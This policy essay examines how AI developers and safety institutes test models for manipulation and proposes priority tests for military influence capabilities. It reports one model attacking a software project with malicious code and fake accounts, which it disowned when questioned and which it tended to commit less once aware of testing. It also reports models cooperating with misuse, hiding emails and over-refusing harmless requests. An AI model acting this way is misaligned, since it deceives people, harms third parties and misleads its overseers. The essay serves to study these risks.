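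xAI, the developer of Grok, still tests for harmful manipulation, using a game that OpenAI devised. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret word within 15 turns, without saying it first or letting the other guess it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model won 8 per cent of its games against a small older Grok model, while Grok 4 had won 13 per cent. xAI concluded that the new model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at such a simple task.

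That conclusion doesn't follow, because tricking a chatbot into saying a word has little in common with changing a person's opinion of a policy. Zaman and colleagues found that models ranked differently even on tasks that were more alike. Another result in the same document may matter more to an influence unit. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of audit scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4.

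Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, sets no threshold for persuasion. But in 2024 the company published a study of how persuasive its models were, and it reports on influence operations it catches. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

Chinese companies have published much less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, none of them Chinese. The list predates Google's April 2026 update. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory included large-scale persuasion and manipulation in a risk framework it published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a consultancy, but the framework doesn't bind companies such as DeepSeek. Outsiders can still test Chinese models, as Zaman and colleagues did. When given permission,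 DeepSeek V4 Pro withheld unwelcome emails 25 percentage points more often than other emails, a smaller gap than Gemini, Grok or Llama showed.

### European rules and a British accident

The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experimenters can't ethically inflict such harm on volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small changes in belief and behaviour instead. They argued that even a failed attempt to bypass someone's reasoning does some harm.

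The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four severe risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer's framework posted by METR (2025) uses the same four. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, a risk it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

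The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. That matches the two kinds of target in the military texts better than Google's critical level does. But the code leaves the choice of tests largely to developers, so a developer could comply by running experiments on ordinary volunteers. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does little to restrain an armed force that builds its own.

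In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and helped run the *Science* trials on political persuasion. Its most striking evidence on manipulation came from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

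The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who only asked it about right and wrong would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

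The incident is evidence of propensity because the model invented a crowd to pressure one person whose decision it needed, though nobody had set it a persuasion task. It aimed fake accounts at an individual, whereas Chinese authors wanted them for mass audiences. One incident can't show how often models would do this, or whether the pressure would work on a maintainer, let alone on a military officer.

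None of the planned tests would likely have revealed this behaviour, because each gives the model a narrower task. In the table, "one conversation" means the model doesn't return to the same target later.

| Test | One conversation or many? | Who is the target? | People or simulations? | What does it score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | One | Ordinary volunteers | People | Beliefs, small actions and manipulative techniques |
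| Science trials | One | Ordinary volunteers | People | Opinions, some of them again a month later |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | One | An invented user who disagrees | Simulations | Whether the model tries |
| Zaman and colleagues | One game or task | AI players and jurors, a scripted buyer, an email user | Simulations | Lies, bias, hidden messages or jurors' beliefs, depending on the task |
| MakeMeSay, as used by xAI | One game of up to 15 turns | A small older AI model | Simulations | Whether the target says the secret word |

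## Which manipulation tests should come first

The case for testing AI models for what militaries want has three premises: militaries pursue the capabilities valued in their texts, frontier models could help them perform better, and current tests miss part of what matters. If all three hold, and developers and government institutes can run the missing tests safely and learn something from the results, they should shift some of their testing to these capabilities.

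### How well the premises hold up

Militaries do only some of what their theorists propose. PLA writers wanted profiles and forgeries, and the PLA asked companies to build both. Probasco and colleagues describe an early "cognitive targeting" campaign in which Beijing published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers. But the leaked Russian plans contained nothing about modelling a commander. Continued spending on a method doesn't prove that anyone believes it works. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that Chinese agencies may keep funding weak influence campaigns because each wants to please Xi Jinping.

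Texts can also leave out capabilities that governments want. NATO authors seldom ask for AI that predicts a foreign leader, but the CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The texts are therefore useful for listing capabilities to test, but purchases and observed campaigns should count for more in deciding which to test first.

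There is good evidence that frontier models improve performance, but most of it doesn't compare them with models an army could download. An earlier experiment found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The four newer models that Chen and colleagues compared with a campaign video all beat it, by between 5 points (Grok 4) and 9 points (Claude Sonnet 4). All four were closed models, so the experiment doesn't show what an army would gain by using one instead of a downloadable model.

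*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does include such a model. GLM-4.7, which is open-weight, succeeded in 97.1 per cent of attempts to reverse an attitude, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded in 98.8 per cent. These rates are too close to 100 to show which model is more persuasive. The average change in opinion varied more. It was 5.21 for Gemini, 4.87 for Claude, 3.97 for GLM and 2.69 for GPT-5.2, so the open model scored below two of the closed models and above the third. The paper defines persuasion to include changing an AI's opinions as well as a person's, so these figures may not apply to people.

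It is easier to show that current tests have gaps than to say which tests should come first. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records and found 12 relevant papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. The true number is probably higher, because they searched mainly titles and abstracts and, as they point out, governments and vendors have reasons to keep such tests secret. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses 19 public benchmarks to cover the four risks in the EU's code of practice, including manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers. But a benchmark scores a model's answers and can't show whether a decision-maker would act on them.

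Testers also rarely specify who they think will misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that, before testing, they describe this person or group's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang developed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A version for influence operations would need to add access to an audience, because many of the known campaigns published material that nobody read.

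### Seven candidates

Four criteria can help testers choose between the candidates:

- **Value:** how much texts, purchases and campaigns suggest that militaries want the capability.
- **Uplift:** how much a frontier model adds to what an open-weight model already offers.
- **Gap:** how little the published tests measure it.
- **Feasibility:** how easily researchers could run a safe and valid test.

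Each score runs from 1 to 5, and a higher score is a reason to test sooner. The scores are judgements, so a one-point difference between two totals means little.

| Candidate | Value | Uplift | Gap | Feasibility | Total | Total with uplift doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling and choice of target | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| Resistance to planted sources | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 21 |
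| Sustained coordinated personas | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| Predicting a specific decision-maker | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Synthetic media in less-resourced languages | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| One-to-one belief change | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Refusal of state-style requests | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 12 |

Doubling the weight of uplift moves resistance to planted sources above profiling, and prediction above personas. The same two candidates stay at the top.

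**Profiling** scores highest because all three militaries have a use for it and none of the developers' tests described so far measures it. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) shows that a test is possible. Its AI system collected volunteers' public social media data and inferred things they had not disclosed, such as their communication style. The inferences scored 4.73 out of 5 for accuracy. The system also predicted, better than chance, how each volunteer would rank several personalised approaches. It did far better than older tools based on fixed rules, but that comparison doesn't measure frontier models' advantage over open-weight ones, so uplift gets a middling 3.

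**Resistance to planted sources** fits the uplift criterion badly, because the model is the victim's assistant and the attacker doesn't use it. It scores 5 on uplift because an attacker can't get round a well-defended assistant by downloading a different one. A stricter reader could score uplift as 1, since the attacker gains no tool, and the total would then fall to 12, level with synthetic media.

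**Sustained personas** are what Chinese authors want most, but small models may already be good enough. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran four small models on ordinary hardware, gave them eight political personas and had them write 11,520 replies to Reddit debates. Persona design affected the replies more than the choice of model did. One of the four models judged all the replies, with no human raters, so their quality is uncertain. Each reply was also a single contribution to a thread. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses "swarm" only for agents that keep partly persistent identities, share information, adapt to feedback and pursue a goal with some autonomy. A frontier model might add much more in such a swarm, but Olejnik's experiment didn't test this.

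**Predicting a decision-maker** is possible to a degree, at least for people with a long public record. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built AI versions of 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets American interest rates. They gave each persona the member's public statements and that day's economic figures. The index correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates 69 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a simple baseline. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which suggests this task doesn't need a frontier model. However, the model's training data may have included reports of some of the earlier decisions, and predicting a committee's response to true figures is easier than predicting one general's response to a false report.

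Prediction is harder without such a record. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found that AI "digital twins" of finance chiefs did best when they had the person's earlier survey answers, and predicted newcomers only weakly. A low average error can also mislead. If most people score about 3 out of 5 for a trait, a model that guesses 3 for everybody will look accurate even though it can't tell one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models came close to doing this.

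**Synthetic media** matter to the PLA, which asked for a multilingual deepfake library. Campaigns in smaller languages may face fewer safeguards, since most published tests are in English. But forged video depends heavily on specialised software, and a test would need native speakers as judges and some way to stop the forgeries from spreading outside it.

**One-to-one belief change** ranks low mainly because researchers have already tested it on tens of thousands of people. They should repeat the tests when a new model appears, but another large study of political opinions would add less than a first study of targeting.

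**Refusals** are easy to test, and a good benchmark exists. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 9.0 per cent of cases and Ministral 14B in 90.7 per cent. Ministral also made most of the claims worse by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 44.5 per cent, but it often toned claims down and never made them worse.

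The benchmark includes harmless claims as a control for models that simply refuse politics. Haiku wrote acceptable posts for only 70 per cent of these claims, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, so part of its good score comes from general caution. Refusal gets a 1 for uplift because an operator whom Claude refuses can download Gemma 4 31B, which complied in 78.3 per cent of cases.

### If a free model is already good enough

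The most serious objection to testing frontier models first is Beauchamp-Mustafaga's view that even the original ChatGPT would meet the PLA's basic needs. Later evidence, including Olejnik's personas and the retrained Llama in the *Science* trials, has mostly strengthened this objection. Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting models and more into detecting campaigns.

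The objection seems right for mass posting, but "basic needs" leaves out the harder tasks. Choosing 20 people out of 100,000, or running a thousand accounts that react to one another, may still depend on how good the model is.

Testing frontier models also gives early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Zhang cites estimates that these models trail the frontier by six months to a year. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability to manipulate people, social media companies and defence ministries may have as little as six months to prepare for an open-weight model that can do the same, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

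*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight release by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to existing tools, and notes that most evaluations still don't measure this systematically. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in discussing OpenAI's own open-weight models, points out that looking only at marginal risk can miss small increases that add up over several releases. Suppose each release makes an operator 2 points more effective than the last one did, and developers worry only about increases of 3 points or more (the numbers are invented). After five releases the operator is 10 points more effective, though no single increase was large enough to worry developers. Testers therefore need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rival.

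### Other reasons to test something else

This ranking could be wrong if military texts are a poor guide to what armies do, but it relies on them less than it seems to. Without the value scores, profiling and resistance to planted sources tie for first with 12 points each, and prediction follows with 10. The texts matter more for suggesting candidates that testers had overlooked.

A harder objection is that armies are a small part of the problem. Far more people will talk to a chatbot that sells something than will encounter a fake persona run by a foreign agent, and Akbulut and colleagues found Gemini most effective in finance. Domestic politicians can buy the same tools. A model may also start manipulating people on its own, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the British cybersecurity test.

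The two leading tests would help with some of this. Casoria and Romano list North Korean and Iranian state hackers alongside criminal groups that use social media to pick their victims, so a test of target selection would be relevant to fraud too. Planted reviews can mislead a shopper's AI assistant in much the same way that planted reports can mislead an officer's. But neither test would show whether a model manipulates people on its own initiative. Zaman and colleagues found that manipulation in one setting hardly predicts manipulation in another, so developers should not cut tests of the model's own conduct to make room for military tests. The obvious tests to cut are repeated measurements of political persuasion.

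Attackers could also learn from a detailed published test, for example from a list of the ten profiles a model exploited best. Researchers can publish the design, baselines and overall scores while keeping back the prompts and the most successful approaches. Outsiders then can't check the work, just as they can't check Google DeepMind's unpublished alert threshold. Pozniak and Sania suggest giving outside auditors secure access and using invented scenarios that contain no classified data, which would partly solve this problem.

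### Does it matter which government asks?

NATO governments are customers of AI companies as well as possible targets of influence operations. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across 18 American intelligence agencies were using an AI system developed by the CIA, and that the CIA used models from several commercial providers. Developers must therefore decide whether to judge requests for help with influence by their content or by who makes them.

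InfoOps Bench can't help with this, because all its hostile claims come from Russia, China and Iran. Quelle and colleagues chose those states for their authoritarian governments and well-documented operations, which is a reasonable way to study their propaganda. But a model could get a perfect score and still write the posts for the Pentagon's campaign against the Sinovac vaccine. The researchers also argue that a model which repackages even an accurate claim for a state campaign is taking part in it. Yet none of their prompts mentions where a claim came from, so a model could meet that standard only by refusing accurate claims from everybody. (The headline scores leave out claims that their fact-checking found to be true.)

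The benchmark tested for bias in only one direction, because it included well-founded claims critical of China but no matching set critical of the United States or its allies. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96 per cent of harmless claims but only 18 per cent of the claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 wrote posts for 70 per cent of the harmless claims and 83 per cent of those critical of China. A fairer benchmark would send the same request several times, changing only the countries, and report any difference in refusal rates.

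The best argument for judging by government is that an elected government that answers to courts and a free press may be less likely to abuse a tool than one that jails its critics. Developers have to obey sanctions in any case. But a model can't verify that a user works for the government they name, and a covert operator will lie. The Philippine campaign also shows that democratic oversight doesn't reliably prevent this kind of abuse.

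Developers could use both standards for different decisions. They can decide openly, by contract and under the law, which governments to serve. The model's rules should then depend on the content: who is being deceived, how, and what harm could follow. The model could translate a truthful surrender leaflet for any permitted customer, but it should refuse every customer who asks it to invent Filipino citizens to frighten people away from a vaccine. Deceiving an enemy headquarters is a harder case, since the law of war allows many such ruses. A developer that wants to help with them should say so in its policy, so that the exception doesn't depend on which country the prompt names.

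### A test of choosing targets

A valid test of profiling has to measure how well a model identifies people whose behavior a message would change, as distinct from people who would act that way anyway. Researchers could recruit adults who agree to let AI models read their public posts and to receive a harmless invitation at some point, such as to a free first-aid class. Each model ranks the participants by how much an invitation would raise their chance of signing up. The researchers then send an identically worded invitation to a random half of all the participants and leave a public sign-up page open to the rest.

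Suppose that among the people model A ranked highest, 30 per cent of those invited to a first-aid class sign up, but so do 27 per cent of those not invited. Most of those who sign up would have done so without an invitation. Among the people model B ranked highest, suppose 15 per cent sign up when invited and 5 per cent when not. Model B is better at choosing targets because an invitation raises sign-ups by 10 percentage points among its choices and only 3 among model A's, even though model A's choices sign up twice as often when invited.

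Because the invitations don't depend on the rankings, the same group of participants can be used to test every model. The baselines should include random choice, a simple statistical program, the best open-weight model, and human analysts working with and without the frontier model. A second round could let each model choose among several messages for each person. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) did this with health messages, comparing the models' choices with random ones and with the messages people themselves rated highest.

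The test would have to be large. With 4,000 participants, a model's top tenth is 400 people, about 200 of them invited, and the margin of error on the example's 10-point effect would be roughly 6 points either way. With 16,000 participants, the margin falls to about 3 points, or 4 when comparing two models that chose different people. Even a test of that size would be much smaller than the *Science* trials.

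Before testing begins, researchers should decide what result would trigger action. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for weapons of mass destruction. It compares people who had the model with people who didn't, and checks the difference against a review threshold. It also found that a model's help with making a plan from scratch can differ from its help with improving an existing one, which is a reason to test novices and trained analysts separately.

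For targeting, a developer might reasonably restrict its model if the model's effect is at least 5 points larger than the open-weight model's and the margin of error on that difference excludes zero. It would then limit bulk profiling of named people to verified customers and watch for other accounts that attempt it. If the frontier and open-weight models both doubled the effect of random choice, restricting the frontier model would achieve little, so the developer should instead warn social media companies and the organisations whose staff are likely targets.

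Inviting someone to a first-aid class is very different from asking them to betray their unit, so the test would show how well a model chooses among people, but not how many of them would take a serious risk.

### A test of planted sources

The second test needs people who make decisions under pressure, such as staff officers and emergency planners. They would work through a crisis between invented countries, using a closed library of reports that never reaches the internet. Researchers would randomly decide whether each participant has an AI assistant and whether the library contains planted reports of an enemy withdrawal. Participants then choose to mobilise or wait. These results are invented:

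| | Wait, no planted reports | Wait, with planted reports | Effect of the planted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without AI | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Reading with the assistant | 22% | 40% | 18 points |

The assistant itself contributes 8 of the 18 points in the second row. The planted reports would have misled some people anyway, so a tester who looked only at that row would overstate the assistant's effect. The researchers should also record how often the assistant's summaries state the planted claim as fact, which they can do thousands of times without any participants. Another version could use contradictory reports and measure how long people delay, since no published test covers that.

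Some of the surprising reports must be true, because an assistant that ignores every unusual report would resist all the planted ones but miss a real attack. Haiku's caution similarly improves its score on InfoOps Bench. The scenario should also look like ordinary office work, because frontier models increasingly detect tests.

Test results with search switched on matter most. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training text. This is a useful precaution, but it does not keep out false reports that an assistant later finds through search.

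Reducing the margin of error on those 8 points to 8 points would take around 2,000 decisions. There are too few willing officers for each to decide only once, so each would have to work through perhaps ten different crises. Simulated officers would be cheaper but risky. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, predicted the results of five experiments on humans more accurately than the results of the same experiments on those humans' digital twins. Because the twins were harder to predict than the humans, a headquarters should not rely on them to stand in for its staff.

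The developer should act on any clear sign that planted reports mislead people more with the assistant than without it. It would then stop offering the model for command work until the model's summaries show which sources support each claim and mark claims that rest on a single origin. It would also warn the headquarters that already use the model. The availability of open-weight models doesn't weaken the case for acting here, because the customer is the one at risk and so has a strong reason to choose the safer assistant.
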